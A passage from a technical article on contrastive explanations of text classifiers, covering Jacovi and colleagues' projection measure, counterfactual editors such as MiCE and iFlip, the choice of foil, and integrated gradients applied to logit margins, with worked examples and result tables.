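For example, let the summary h be (2, 1), and let the weights be (1, 1) for dentist, (0.5, 1) for surgeon and (0, −1) for nurse. These give the earlier logits of 3, 2 and −1. The direction u is (0.5, 0), so the projection turns h into (2, 0) and the logits into 2, 1 and 0. Dentist still leads surgeon by 1, but nurse's probability rises from 0.01 to 0.09 because the projection removes the second number, which supported dentist and surgeon equally and counted against nurse. The logits of dentist and surgeon both fall by 1, although Jacovi and colleagues write that discarding such directions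 does not influence the logits of the fact and the foil.

To find out which parts of a text matter for the contrast, they change something and measure how the balance between the two labels shifts. Their measure, δ, uses the fact's share of the probability that fact and foil have between them:

share = p(fact) ÷ (p(fact) + p(foil))

δ = share before the change − share after it

If a and b are the logits of the fact and the foil, softmax makes p(fact) proportional to eᵃ and p(foil) to eᵇ. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by eᵃ gives

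share = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(a − b))

This is the sigmoid function of the margin, an S-shaped curve that is 0.5 when the margin is 0 and approaches 1 as the margin grows. So δ is the drop in the sigmoid of the margin and does not depend on the third label.

The projection does not alter the margin, so it has no effect on δ. An analyst who masks a word and compares the two logits gets the same δ without projecting anything.

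δ also depends on how confident the model was initially. A word whose removal lowers the margin from 1 to −1 has a δ of 0.46, while one that lowers it from 6 to 4 has a δ of 0.02, although both contributed 2 to the margin. A small δ can mean that the word hardly matters or that the foil was already much less likely than the predicted label.

Jacovi and colleagues either replace words with the mask token, which suits RoBERTa because it was trained on text with masked words, or remove a concept, such as gender, from the summary h. To remove a concept, they train a linear classifier to detect it in h, delete the direction the classifier relies on, and repeat until no linear classifier can detect the concept. This leaves any nonlinear traces in place. If removing the concept has no effect, this shows only that the final layer did not use it, since earlier layers may have.

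They first checked the method by planting label-specific tokens in MultiNLI, and the words and foils with the highest δ did correspond to the planted tokens. They then studied tendencies that earlier work had found in models for this task, whose labels are entailment (the second sentence follows from the first), contradiction and neutral. One is to predict entailment when all the content words of the second sentence also occur in the first. Removing this overlap from the summary lowered entailment's share against neutral by 0.433, but its share against contradiction by only 0.006. This fits the model's predictions for pairs with the overlap, which were 64% entailment, 29% contradiction and 6% neutral. The model therefore uses overlap mostly to rule out neutral, a detail missing from the description "uses overlap to predict entailment".

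For negation, concept removal was inconclusive, so two of the researchers rewrote sentences by hand to include a negating word without changing the meaning. This shifted the model towards contradiction by 0.195 relative to entailment and by 0.051 relative to neutral. This evidence is more direct than the evidence for overlap, because the researchers changed the text instead of an internal summary.

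Models can often guess the label from the second sentence alone, but this known shortcut did not turn out to be contrastive. When Jacovi and colleagues removed the concept that marks pairs where such guessing works, they found almost no effect on MultiNLI (−0.005 against contradiction and −0.031 against neutral). On SNLI, a similar dataset where guessing is easier, the effects were large against both foils (0.505 and 0.463).

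### Gender in the biographies

The BIOS experiments use a RoBERTa model that assigns biographies to 27 occupations with 87.5% accuracy. Jacovi and colleagues removed gender from the summary and looked for the pairs of occupations whose balance shifted most.

| Fact and foil | Share of men in each | δ |
|---|---|---|
| paralegal rather than attorney | 9% and 62% | 0.804 |
| professor rather than teacher | 55% and 41% | 0.225 |
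| accountant rather than psychologist | 63% and 37% | 0.108 |
| nurse rather than physician | 9% and 47% | 0.084 |
| teacher rather than poet | 41% and 53% | 0.072 |

Most of these pairs involve similar work but different proportions of men, which suggests that the model relies on gender when the job descriptions are hard to tell apart. Removing gender deletes "male" and "female" together, so Jacovi and colleagues determined which of the two occupations each gender supported by comparing the deleted direction with u, rather than by reading the sign of δ.

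Masking names and pronouns instead gave a δ of 0.105 for paralegal against attorney, about an eighth of the 0.804 in the table, and 0.035 for nurse against physician. Other words in a biography may still have revealed the person's gender. Concept removal may also have deleted more than gender. Since 91% of the paralegals are women, a direction that predicts gender probably also helps predict whether someone is a paralegal. The experiments do not separate these explanations, so 0.804 is best read as an upper estimate of the effect of gender on this pair.

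In one further test, the projection itself does affect the result. Jacovi and colleagues applied it without masking or removing anything. Here δ would always be zero, so they measured how far the probabilities of all 27 occupations moved, using a symmetrised Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical. For biographies that the model labelled attorney, keeping only the contrast with disc jockey moved the probabilities by 0.53, and keeping only the contrast with paralegal moved them by 2.20. The contrast with disc jockey therefore captures much more of what the model needs to predict attorney than the contrast with paralegal, which is a fine distinction within the law.

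### Editing the text until the label changes

The third form of contrastive explanation produces a new text. Instead of scoring words, it shows a small change that would have led the model to choose the foil. Ross, Marasović and Peters (2020), in *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)*, use a second model, T5, as an editor. They first train it to write text that fits a given label:

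1. For each training text, compute the gradient of the label's logit and rank the tokens by the size of their gradients.
2. Mask between 20% and 55% of the tokens, starting with the highest-ranked ones.
3. Put the label in front of the masked text and train T5 to restore the missing words.

After this training, T5 has learned which words go with which label. To explain a new prediction, the procedure asks it to fill gaps while giving it the wrong label on purpose:

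1. Mask some of the tokens with the largest gradients and put the foil in front of the text.
2. Let T5 write 15 versions of the missing words, and run the classifier on each version.
3. Search for the smallest share of masked tokens, up to 55%, that still produces the foil. The search halves the range of possible shares four times.
4. If no version produces the foil, keep the three versions with the highest foil probability and edit them again, for at most three rounds.

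Ross and colleagues tested this on a RoBERTa classifier for each of three tasks: IMDB film reviews, newsgroup posts with six topics, and RACE, a multiple-choice reading test. They measured the size of an edit as the number of words inserted, deleted or replaced, divided by the length of the original.

| | IMDB | Newsgroups | RACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edits that reached the foil | 100% | 99.2% | 91.5% |
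| Size of edit | 17.3% | 26.1% | 33.1% |
| Size with random masks in training | 25.7% | 37.8% | 44.0% |
| Size with an editor that skipped training | 36.0% | 41.8% | not tested |

Even the untrained editor changed the prediction to the foil in at least 94% of cases, because the search tries so many candidates. Training and gradients make the edits smaller. The edited texts were also about as fluent as the originals, which Ross and colleagues measured by how predictable the texts were to a language model.

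One of the edits exposed a fault in the film-review classifier. Changing the rating "7/10" to "4/10" at the end of a glowing review turned the prediction from positive to negative. Ross and colleagues then counted the words in 902 very small edits. When the foil was positive, the edits removed low ratings and inserted high ones more often than the words' overall frequency would predict, and the reverse held when the foil was negative. This reliance on ratings is the same shortcut that motivated the planted-token experiments of Bastings and colleagues. An attribution would also have highlighted "7/10", but the edit also shows that changing the rating is enough to reverse the label while the praise stays in place.

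An edit shows one way to reach the foil, and others may exist. Ross and colleagues compared MiCE's edits with those people had made to 76 reviews to change the true label. The edits were similar in size, 17.9% for MiCE and 14.9% for people, but MiCE changed only 30% of the words that people had changed. The people were trying to change the review's meaning, while MiCE was designed to change the classifier's output, so the low overlap does not make MiCE's edits wrong.

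MiCE's edits are also not strictly minimal, despite its name. Part of an edit might have been enough to reach the foil, but checking every part would take too long. MiCE already takes about 15 seconds for a review of 230 tokens. Smaller edits are not always better, though. *CREST* (2023) varied how much of a text an editor could rewrite and found that the tightest limits produced worse edits.

### Other ways to write the edit

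Polyjuice, a 2021 system, uses a GPT-2 model trained on pairs of original and edited sentences. The user can ask for one of eight kinds of edit, including negation, insertion, deletion and a change of quantifier, according to *Improving Classifier Robustness through Active Generation of Pairwise Counterfactuals* (2023). Polyjuice does not use the classifier to write the edits. According to *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), the edits become an explanation only if someone then runs the classifier on them and keeps those that change its prediction. Polyjuice also needs example edits for training, and many classification tasks have none, according to *TIGTEC* (2023).

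CAT, introduced by Chemmengath, Azad and colleagues (2021) in *Let the CAT out of the bag*, first applies an attribution method such as integrated gradients to the classifier to decide where to edit the text. It then uses BERT to produce possible replacements, insertions or deletions at those places. To choose among them, it also runs 42 small classifiers that detect topics such as medicine or politics, and prefers an edit that clearly changes a few topics. The explanation lists these topics along with the new text. One headline was that many technologies may be a waste of time and money. Replacing "technologies" with "jobs" changed its label from science and technology to business.

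Chemmengath and colleagues report that CAT changed the label every time on four datasets by editing 7% to 19% of the words. MiCE edited 25% to 42% and changed the label for only 81% of the texts on its hardest dataset. But CAT can choose whichever other label is easiest to reach, while MiCE has to reach a given foil, so the comparison probably favors CAT. Some of CAT's small edits also produce strange text. For example, it moved "US shows flexibility on Israeli settlements" from world news to technology by inserting the word "virtual". A developer can still learn something from such an edit about the classifier's dependence on single words.

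### Language models as editors

Large language models can write an edit from a plain instruction, without special training. FIZLE, the method in *Zero-shot LLM-guided Counterfactual Generation* (2024), does this in two versions. The naive version asks the model to change the text so that it fits another label. The guided version first asks the model which words are important, then has it edit some of them.

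McAleese and Keane (2024), in *A Comparative Analysis of Counterfactual Explanation Methods for Text Classifiers*, used GPT-4-Turbo to run both versions and compared them with three older methods, Polyjuice, HotFlip and CLOSS. HotFlip uses gradients to find the token swaps that most affect the classifier, whether or not they make sense. CLOSS also uses gradients, but only considers swaps that are plausible according to a language model. McAleese and Keane tested the methods on BERT classifiers for SST-2 and QNLI, using 1,000 texts from each dataset. The QNLI task is to decide whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. Similarity in the table runs from 0 to 1, and lower perplexity, measured with GPT-2, indicates more natural text.

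| Method | Label changed, SST-2 | Label changed, QNLI | Similarity, SST-2 | Similarity, QNLI | Perplexity, SST-2 | Perplexity, QNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotFlip | 63% | 88% | 0.86 | 0.92 | 653 | 132 |
| CLOSS | 96% | 99% | 0.75 | 0.95 | 489 | 102 |
| Polyjuice | 35% | 39% | 0.53 | 0.69 | 139 | 80 |
| FIZLE, naive | 88% | 42% | 0.70 | 0.77 | 277 | 69 |
| FIZLE, guided | 85% | 26% | 0.72 | 0.85 | 312 | 80 |

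CLOSS nearly always changed the label, and the language models wrote more natural text. Polyjuice's perplexity on film reviews was low partly because it rewrote them so freely. McAleese and Keane conclude that on QNLI an editor needs the classifier's gradients to find the words that matter.

The low QNLI figures can also be read another way. *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* distinguishes edits that change a model's prediction, which serve as explanations, from edits that change the true label, which serve as training data. That 2026 study examines the first kind, but telling GPT-4 to make a text fit another label amounts to requesting the second. If GPT-4 removes the answer from a sentence and BERT still predicts that the answer is there, the edit has failed as a contrastive explanation but may have revealed an error in BERT.

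One remedy is to show the language model the classifier's prediction and let it try again. *iFlip* (Wang, Wang and Feldhus, 2026) repeats this until the classifier outputs the foil. After each failed attempt, the language model receives feedback, which can be the classifier's confidence, a list of words with high attributions, or the language model's own written criticism. The paper tests three language models with between 7 and 70 billion parameters. These models are recent, but the classifier is again BERT, which dates from 2018.

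With Llama 3.3 as the editor and written criticism as the feedback, the loop changed the label for 99.6% of IMDb reviews and 90.0% of AG News articles. FIZLE, which makes only one attempt, changed 92.4% and 41.6% with the same editor. The loop's rates were lower on the sentence pairs in SNLI, at 68.0% when it edited the second sentence and 56.6% when it edited the first. Although the algorithm requires the edited text to receive the foil label, the published rates count any change of label, so they are more lenient than MiCE's when there are more than two labels.

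On news articles, the loop's extra flips came with larger changes to the text. Similarity to the original fell from 0.71 for FIZLE to 0.53 for the loop, and perplexity rose from 57 to 64. The similarity score compares the overall meaning of the two texts and does not count altered words, so it is a poor guide to how short the explanation is. This is especially true because Wang and colleagues observed that the language models often rephrased entire sentences instead of changing the identified words.

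Most of the improvement over FIZLE came from trying repeatedly and stopping at the first success, rather than from the feedback. With the smallest editor, OLMo2-7B, FIZLE changed the label of 30.8% of AG News articles, while the loop without any feedback changed 74.2%. Pointing the editor to the words with the highest SHAP attributions raised this to 80.2%, but pointing it to random words gave 79.4%. Averaged over datasets and methods, directing the editor to the most important words instead of the least important ones raised the success rate by about 1% and reduced the amount of editing by 11%.

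### Choosing the foil

All these methods need a foil, and the usual default is the label with the second-highest probability. MiCE's main tests used this label, which is the easiest foil to reach as measured by probability. Its high success rates may therefore not hold for foils to which the model assigns a very low probability.

In *GRACE*, Le, Wang and Lee (2020) explain classifiers of tabular data, and instead contrast the predicted label with the one whose boundary lies closest to the input. They estimate the distance to each boundary by dividing the gap between the predicted label's score and the other label's score by the size of the difference between the two scores' gradients. Suppose dentist leads surgeon by 1 and nurse by 4. If one unit of change in the input can close the first gap by 0.5 and the second by 4, the boundary with surgeon is 2 units away and the boundary with nurse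 is 1 unit away. The method therefore picks nurse, even though surgeon is the runner-up.

A developer looking for the cause of an error can use the correct label as the foil. In one RACE passage, a man who has been up in a friend's small plane thanks him for "those two trips" and then jokes that they were his first and his last. The classifier answered that he had flown twice. Ross and colleagues set the foil to the correct answer, "only once", and the resulting edit changed the joke, which suggests that the model had taken it literally. Jacovi and colleagues also used the correct label as the foil to find the words behind errors on SNLI. The word with the highest δ for one of the foils, usually the correct label, tended to match the word that an explanation without a foil had picked, so the ordinary explanation may have been making an implicit comparison with that foil. The correct label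 can serve as the foil only when someone knows it and the model predicted a different one.

A user's foil is often the label they expected. In another RACE passage, a couple write that they will meet their guests at the train station, and the classifier concludes that the guests are coming by train. A reader who expected them to walk would ask why the answer is not "on foot". MiCE replaced the station with "your home on foot", which changed the prediction to "on foot". The same edit would not help someone who expected the guests to come by car.

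A poorly chosen foil can make an explanation uninformative. Nearly every medical word helps explain why a biography belongs to a dentist rather than an accountant, so the reader learns little about how the model distinguishes dentists from surgeons. The measure δ is also unreliable for such a foil, because it shrinks towards zero when the model already assigns the foil almost no probability.

A foil can also hide a fault in the model, because the explanation omits whatever supports both labels equally. In BIOS, nurses and paralegals are both 91% women. When Jacovi and colleagues masked names and pronouns in the biographies that the model had labelled nurse, the average δ was 0.035 with physician as the foil and 0.0007 with paralegal. Some of that difference may come from the model's greater certainty that a nurse is not a paralegal. But an auditor who asked only why the model chose nurse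 rather than paralegal would have found almost no sign that it relied on names and pronouns.

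## Can integrated gradients itself be made contrastive?

Integrated gradients becomes contrastive when the analyst uses the margin between the fact's and the foil's logits as the target score. The rest of the method stays the same. Attributing each logit separately, then subtracting the foil's attributions from the fact's word by word, gives exactly the same numbers.

### The proof

Let F be the fact's logit and G the foil's. The gradient of a difference is the difference of the gradients, and the same holds for integrals, so

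IG_i(F − G) = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂x_i − ∂G/∂x_i) dα = IG_i(F) − IG_i(G)

This is the linearity axiom with weights of 1 and −1. Completeness follows if we add up both sides over all the input numbers:

sum of IG_i(F − G) = [F(x) − F(x′)] − [G(x) − G(x′)] = margin at x − margin at x′

Sundararajan and colleagues define attribution for a network whose output lies between 0 and 1, and a margin can fall outside that range. But their completeness result covers any real-valued function that is differentiable almost everywhere.

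The subtraction requires the same baseline and path for both labels. It's exact even when the integral is approximated with few steps, provided both labels use the same steps.

Integrated gradients therefore avoids the double counting in the contrastive methods from the previous section. With the surgeon logit used there, x₁ + 5x₂, it assigns 3 to "dental" and −2 to "surgery", which sum to the margin of 1.

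### One text, two foils

Adding a third label shows how much the explanation depends on the foil. The dentist logit is still 3x₁ + 2x₂ + 2x₁x₂, where x₁ stands for "dental" and x₂ for "surgery", but now the surgeon logit is 4x₂ and the nurse logit is x₁. All three are 0 for an empty text, and for "dental surgery" they are 7, 4 and 1.

| Target score | dental | surgery | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dentist logit | 4 | 3 | 7 |
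| Surgeon logit | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Nurse logit | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Dentist rather than surgeon | 4 | −1 | 3 |
| Dentist rather than nurse | 3 | 3 | 6 |

"Surgery" counts against dentist when the foil is surgeon, but it counts for dentist as much as "dental" does when the foil is nurse. Its score of 3 for the dentist logit is correct, but a reader who took that score as evidence for dentist over surgeon would have the sign wrong.

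Contrastive scores can also be added. The scores for "surgeon rather than nurse" are −1 and 4, and adding them to the scores for "dentist rather than surgeon" gives 3 and 3, the scores for "dentist rather than nurse". An analyst who has computed one attribution per label can therefore get the scores for every pair by subtraction, so 28 attributions cover all 378 pairs of occupations in BIOS. If only one pair matters, taking the gradient of the margin directly requires less computation, about as much as explaining a single logit.

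This no longer holds if the analyst rescales the attributions before subtracting them. Suppose the analyst makes each label's scores sum to 1. "Dental" then scores 0.57 for dentist and 0 for surgeon, while "surgery" scores 0.43 and 1. The differences are 0.57 and −0.57, so the words look like equally strong opposites, although "dental" has four times the effect of "surgery".

Completeness also covers only the change in the margin from the baseline. An output layer usually adds a fixed number, called a bias, to each logit. If dentist had a bias of 2, its lead over surgeon would be 2 for the empty text and 5 for "dental surgery", but the scores for "dental" and "surgery" would still add up to 3. The other 2 comes from the bias, so a report of the scores should include the margin at the baseline.

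### A shift that the probabilities cannot show

Suppose a second classifier is identical except that it adds 5x₂ to all three logits. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so the two classifiers give every text the same probabilities. But the attribution of "surgery" for the dentist logit rises from 3 to 8. Its attributions for the margins stay at −1 against surgeon and 3 against nurse, because the added term cancels in the subtraction.

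Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, show more generally that adding the same function of the input to every logit can change the logits' gradients arbitrarily without affecting the probabilities or the training loss. They conclude that individual logits are "meaningless on their own". In a classifier of the form W·enc(x), adding the same vector to every row of W can change the gradients while leaving the probabilities unchanged. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) checks this numerically on a random output layer with 10 labels. Across 100 altered versions, which also expressed the summary enc(x) in different coordinates, no probability changed by more than 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁴, which is rounding error.

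Integrated gradients technically does not violate implementation invariance here, because the axiom applies only to networks with equal outputs and the two dentist logits differ. But someone who sees only the probabilities cannot tell the classifiers apart, and integrated gradients still gives "surgery" a different score in each.

The shift can also serve as an attack. In *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, Lerma and Lucas (2023) modified VGG19, a standard image classifier, by adding to every logit a large multiple of the activity in the top left corner of a late layer. They then ran Grad-CAM, a method that uses gradients to draw heat maps over images. The maps for the logits highlighted the top left corner, whether the label was a soccer ball, a maze or a dog, while the maps for the probabilities did not change. Anyone able to edit a shared model could do the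 same, and users could not detect the change from its predictions. Lerma and Lucas did not test integrated gradients, but the same algebra applies to it.

Such a shift can arise without anyone tampering with the model, because it does not change the training loss, as *Weak-Driven Learning* (2026) derives. *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers* (2021) found a systematic shift, rather than random noise, in an image classifier trained to resist small malicious changes: brightening an image shifted its logits. A text classifier could have a similar shift that follows the length of the text, for example, though that is a guess.

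Srinivas and Fleuret tried to explain why logit gradients look sensible in ordinary image networks. They hypothesize that a label's logit also acts as a rough model of inputs with that label. In their experiments on small images, strengthening this property during training made the gradients more explanatory, and weakening it made them less so. If the same holds for text, an attribution for the dentist logit partly shows which words are typical of dentists' biographies, including words that are just as typical of surgeons' biographies.

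### Explaining a probability

Probabilities are immune to the shift because explaining one is already a contrast. Write z(j) for the logit of label j and t for the label to explain. The logarithm of softmax is

log p(t) = z(t) − log Σ e^z(j)

Its gradient is the gradient of z(t) minus an average of the gradients of all the logits, weighted by the labels' probabilities:

∇log p(t) = ∇z(t) − Σ p(j) ∇z(j)

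The probabilities sum to 1, so we can move ∇z(t) inside the sum. Since ∇p(t) equals p(t) times ∇log p(t), this gives

∇p(t) = p(t) Σ p(j) ∇(z(t) − z(j))

Each term is the gradient of the margin between the label and another label, multiplied by that other label's probability. The label's margin with itself is 0, so it drops out. For "dental surgery", the probabilities are 0.950 for dentist, 0.047 for surgeon and 0.002 for nurse, so surgeon has 95% of the weight among the other labels.

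*Why Not Other Classes?* (Wang and Wang, 2022) applies this weighted contrast to image classifiers. For one photograph of a black-footed albatross, the network assigns a probability of 0.73 to northern fulmar and 0.22 to albatross. Blurring the areas that count against albatross should raise its probability. When Wang and Wang chose those areas using Grad-CAM on the albatross logit, the probability fell below 0.05, since most of the bird supports both labels. When they used the weighted contrast instead, it rose to about 0.84.

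Averages over a dataset of 200 bird species show the same pattern. For images with a plausible runner-up label, Wang and Wang kept only the areas that each explanation marked as supporting that label, then measured the runner-up's share of the top two labels' combined probability. The share rose from 0.29 to 0.41 with the logit's explanation and to 0.78 with the weighted contrast. Eriksson and colleagues got 0.46 and 0.76 when they repeated the test. The measure compares two labels, so it favours an explanation that also compares labels. The results are therefore stronger evidence that the methods explain different things than that one method is better.

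The equivalence is exact for a gradient at a single point, but integrated gradients uses gradients at many points, and the weights change along the path. At the empty text, surgeon and nurse are equally likely and have equal weight. Surgeon has 82% of the weight halfway along the path and 95% at the end. The table compares the results for the three-label example.

| Target score | dental | surgery |
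|---|---|---|
| Dentist probability | 0.65 | −0.03 |
| Margins mixed with the weights at the real text | 3.95 | −0.81 |
| Log-odds of dentist | 3.79 | −0.14 |

In the mixture of margins, "surgery" is about a fifth as strong as "dental". In the attribution of the probability, it is a twentieth as strong, because "surgery" helps against nurse, and nurse has more weight early in the path. An analyst who wants to contrast the prediction with a particular foil should therefore attribute the margin against that foil rather than the probability.

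Wang and Wang cover integrated gradients only for networks built from ReLU units without biases, explained from a zero baseline. In that case, integrated gradients of a logit equals gradient times input. This result does not cover BERT, which has biases and uses other units. It also applies only to logits, because it requires the output to double whenever the input doubles, and a probability cannot exceed 1.

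The output attributed in the last row of the table is the log-odds, log(p ÷ (1 − p)). Its gradient is the weighted contrast without the factor p(t)(1 − p(t)). That factor makes the gradient of a probability almost vanish once the model is nearly certain. The log-odds suits the question "why dentist and not something else?", and with two labels it equals the margin.

Software can make this choice without the analyst noticing. Wang and Wang point out that integrated gradients was proposed for probabilities, but that classifiers built with PyTorch, a widely used programming library, usually output logits. Popular explanation tools such as Captum therefore often explain the logit by default.

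### When a raw logit is already a contrast

A logit can also be contrastive without softmax. Take a label's margin with each of the K labels, including its margin of 0 with itself, and average them:

(1/K) Σ (z(t) − z(j)) = z(t) − average logit

If the logits sum to zero everywhere on the path, their average is zero, so a label's raw logit equals its average contrast with all K labels, including itself. Averaging over only the other labels multiplies every score by K ÷ (K − 1), which doesn't change the signs or rankings.

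The logits in the three-label example do not sum to zero, but subtracting their average from each one makes them sum to zero without changing the probabilities. The dentist attributions then become 2.33 for "dental" (the average of 0, 4 and 3) and 0.67 for "surgery" (the average of 0, −1 and 3). They would be the same in the classifier with the extra 5x₂, so centring the logits removes an arbitrary shift without requiring a foil.

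Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, do this for language models. Their method subtracts the vocabulary's average output vector from the predicted token's output vector, then traces the resulting score back through the network. They say the result measures how much each part of the model raises the token's probability rather than its raw logit. This is only approximately true, because the average weights every token in the vocabulary equally, while the probability depends mostly on the few highest-scoring alternatives.

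Wang and Wang also tried an average contrast on the 200 bird species, and its heat maps were almost identical to those for the raw logits. Eriksson and colleagues found the same. Wang and Wang's explanation is that the other labels' contributions mostly cancel and dividing by 199 shrinks what remains. The maps would also be similar if the average logit hardly depended on the image, since each score would then grow by a factor of only 200/199.

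With two labels, there is a reason to expect a nearly constant sum. Fine-tuning usually minimises cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the correct label's probability. If p is a label's predicted probability, the gradient of this loss with respect to that label's logit is p − 1 for the correct label and p for any other. *The Z-loss* (2016) notes that these gradients sum to zero. For example, if the model gives the correct label 0.7, they are −0.3 and 0.3. Multiplying them by the summary h gives the gradients for the two rows of output weights. These are exact opposites, so each training step leaves the sum of the rows at its random starting value.

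Let c be the sum of the two logits. Then

fact's logit = ½ margin + ½ c

By linearity, the fact's attribution is half the margin's attribution plus half the attribution of c, the sum of the two logits. If c hardly varies along the path, the two explanations give words the same signs and ranking, and the contrastive scores are twice as large. For example, logits of 2.1 and −1.9 have a margin of 4 and a sum of only 0.2.

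This is a derivation, and it holds only under several conditions:

- The output layer has one row of weights per label, and training starts it from small random values. T5, which writes the label as a word, spreads the loss over its whole vocabulary, so the gradients for "positive" and "negative" are not opposites.
- The training algorithm keeps opposite gradients opposite. Adam, the usual choice for fine-tuning, does so with two labels, although it rescales every weight's step. With three or more labels, the rescaled steps need not sum to zero. Weight decay, which shrinks all weights a little at each step, helps by pulling the sum towards zero.
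- The sum of the logits does not follow the text. The training signal that reaches the earlier layers is a multiple of the difference between the two rows, so it does not push the summary along their sum. But the brightness result shows that a common shift can follow the input without any such push.

Measuring correlations is the only way to tell how closely trained classifiers meet these conditions. The argument also holds only for two labels. With three or more, a logit that equals the average contrast can still differ sharply from the contrast with one foil. For "surgery", the two scores are 0.67 and −1.

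Some two-label classifiers have a single output, which a sigmoid turns into the probability of one label. Wang and Wang prove that, under gradient descent, the weights of such an output are equivalent to the difference between the two rows of a softmax classifier. The output's logit is already the margin between the two labels, so ordinary integrated gradients is contrastive without adjustment.

### Another label or another text?

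In this literature, "contrastive" can also refer to the comparison that integrated gradients always makes between the real text and a baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues justify the baseline on the grounds that people assign blame to a cause by imagining it absent. Zhuo and Ge describe the method as answering why the model predicted A for the input instead of B for the baseline. However, the calculation uses only the score of A, so it explains why that score differs between the two texts.

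So there are two contrasts to keep apart. Input contrast compares the text with another text, and output contrast compares the label with another label. The analyst sets the input contrast through the baseline and the output contrast through the target score. For "dental surgery", the four combinations of two baselines and two target scores give these attributions for "dental" and "surgery":

| Baseline | Dentist logit | Dentist logit minus surgeon logit |
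|---|---|---|
| Empty text | 4 and 3 | 4 and −1 |
| "surgery" | 5 and 0 | 5 and 0 |

If the baseline resembles a surgeon's biography, integrated gradients can't show that "surgery" favours surgeon. The input and the baseline both contain the word, so its embedding doesn't change between them and it gets zero attribution, whichever score the analyst explains. Explaining the foil's logit does show that the word favours surgeon, provided the word is missing from the baseline.

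Another drawback of using real texts as baselines is that the score of "dental" depends on which word happens to be at the same position in the baseline, because integrated gradients moves the embedding at each position from the baseline's token to the input's. Averaging over many baselines reduces this dependence.

A method's name is a poor guide to which contrast it makes. Contrastive Integrated Gradients, which Vu, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Integrated Gradients*, developed for microscope slides of tissue, sounds like the margin method above. They present it as measuring importance relative to a reference class. Its target score, however, is the squared distance between two lists of logits:

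D(x) = ‖z(x) − z(x′)‖²

Here z(x) is the list of all the logits for the input and z(x′) is the list for the baseline. D depends on the class only through the baseline, which for a slide with a tumour consists of patches sampled from slides without one. The attributions sum to D(x) because D is 0 at the baseline, so they satisfy completeness with respect to D.

In the three-label example with an empty baseline, this target score is 49 + 16 + 1 = 66, of which "dental" gets 28.7 and "surgery" 37.3. "Surgery" gets the larger share even though it favours surgeon, because the distance grows whenever any logit moves, in either direction. The score also changes when all logits shift together. Adding 5x₂ to every logit raises the total from 66 to 261.

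With two labels, the method is closer to being contrastive. If the logits sum to zero, the squared distance is half the square of the change in the margin, so a feature that moves the margin in the same direction as the overall change gets a positive score. Two of the three datasets that Vu and colleagues used have two labels. Their main test starts from patches of the opposite class, replaces them with the slide's own patches in order of importance, and measures how soon the classifier gives the right label. On lymph-node slides with breast cancer, the new method scored 0.950 with one classifier, compared with 0.891 for ordinary integrated gradients. With a simpler classifier, the scores were 0.965 and 0.962. Both methods used the same opposite-class baseline, so any gain came from the target score. The gain was very small for the simpler classifier, and the test doesn't assess the signs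 of the attributions, because Vu and colleagues averaged absolute values within each patch.

Han, Lee and Lee (2025) built *Contrast-CAT* for text classifiers such as BERT, and it also contrasts inputs. At every layer, it takes the numbers that represent each token and subtracts the numbers at the same position for a reference text. It multiplies the difference by the gradient of the fact's score, weights the result by attention and sums over the layers. The reference texts are training examples that score below 0.001 on the fact, with 30 for each label. In a two-label task, they are texts that the model confidently assigns to the other label. In BIOS, the references for dentist could include biographies of poets, attorneys and surgeons, and the result would not show which of these occupations the words count against. Zhuo and Ge's IG² also contrasts inputs rather than labels, since it attributes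 only the predicted label's score.

Prabhushankar, Kwon and colleagues (2020), in *Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks*, contrast outputs. They leave the image as it is, name a foil, and compute the gradient of the loss that the network would incur if the foil were the correct label. By the softmax formula, this gradient is

Σ p(j) ∇(z(j) − z(foil))

When the model gives the fact a probability close to 1, the fact's term has almost all the weight, and the gradient is close to the margin's gradient. At lower probabilities, the explanation also includes the reasons for other labels over the foil. To explain why a bird is a spoonbill rather than a flamingo, the method highlights the neck, since a flamingo's neck is longer and S-shaped.

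Their experiments also show that some foils add little to an explanation. ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, has 1,000 labels, so a picture of a bull mastiff has 999 possible foils. For most of them, such as golf ball or minibus, the heat map marked the dog's face, as it did without a foil. The map changed only when the foil was a similar breed. With boxer as the foil, it marked the snout.

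## Do the two kinds of explanation pick out the same words?

Explaining the margin usually ranks words in much the same order as explaining the predicted label's logit, at least for the classifiers that researchers have compared. The two rankings match almost perfectly when there are only two labels. They match least closely for T5, which writes its label as a word. The main evidence comes from a 2023 study by Eberle and colleagues, who fine-tuned RoBERTa, GPT-2 and T5 in three sizes each, from 30 million to 750 million parameters (the numbers a network learns in training).

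They used four English datasets: SST-2, the version of BIOS with five medical occupations, DynaSent and DBpedia-Animals. DynaSent has about 122,000 sentences labelled positive, negative or neutral, but they treat the task as having two labels, and the 473 sentences they explained include no neutral ones. DBpedia-Animals has 10,000 summaries of Wikipedia articles about animal species, which the classifier sorts into eight classes such as bird, fish and insect. On the two sentiment datasets, SST-2 and DynaSent, they tested only the middle-sized RoBERTa.

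For each prediction, they computed one attribution of the predicted label's logit and another of the margin, using three methods: gradient times input and the gradient norm, both described earlier, and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP starts with the output score and passes it back through the network, using a fixed rule at each layer to divide what arrives among that layer's inputs. They did not use integrated gradients. The closest method in the study is gradient times input, which amounts to a one-step version of integrated gradients.

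On SST-2, Eberle and colleagues compared the highest-scoring words with and without a foil, taking as many words from each text as people had marked in it. The two selections had a kappa of 0.99. The scores themselves had a correlation above 0.99 on both sentiment datasets. With more labels, the rank correlations between the two attributions were lower and depended on the model:

| Model | BIOS, small | BIOS, base | BIOS, large | Animals, small | Animals, base | Animals, large |
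|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| GPT-2 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| T5 | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.54 |

The paper does not name the attribution method behind these figures. It is probably LRP, which most of the analysis uses.

### How much similarity should we expect?

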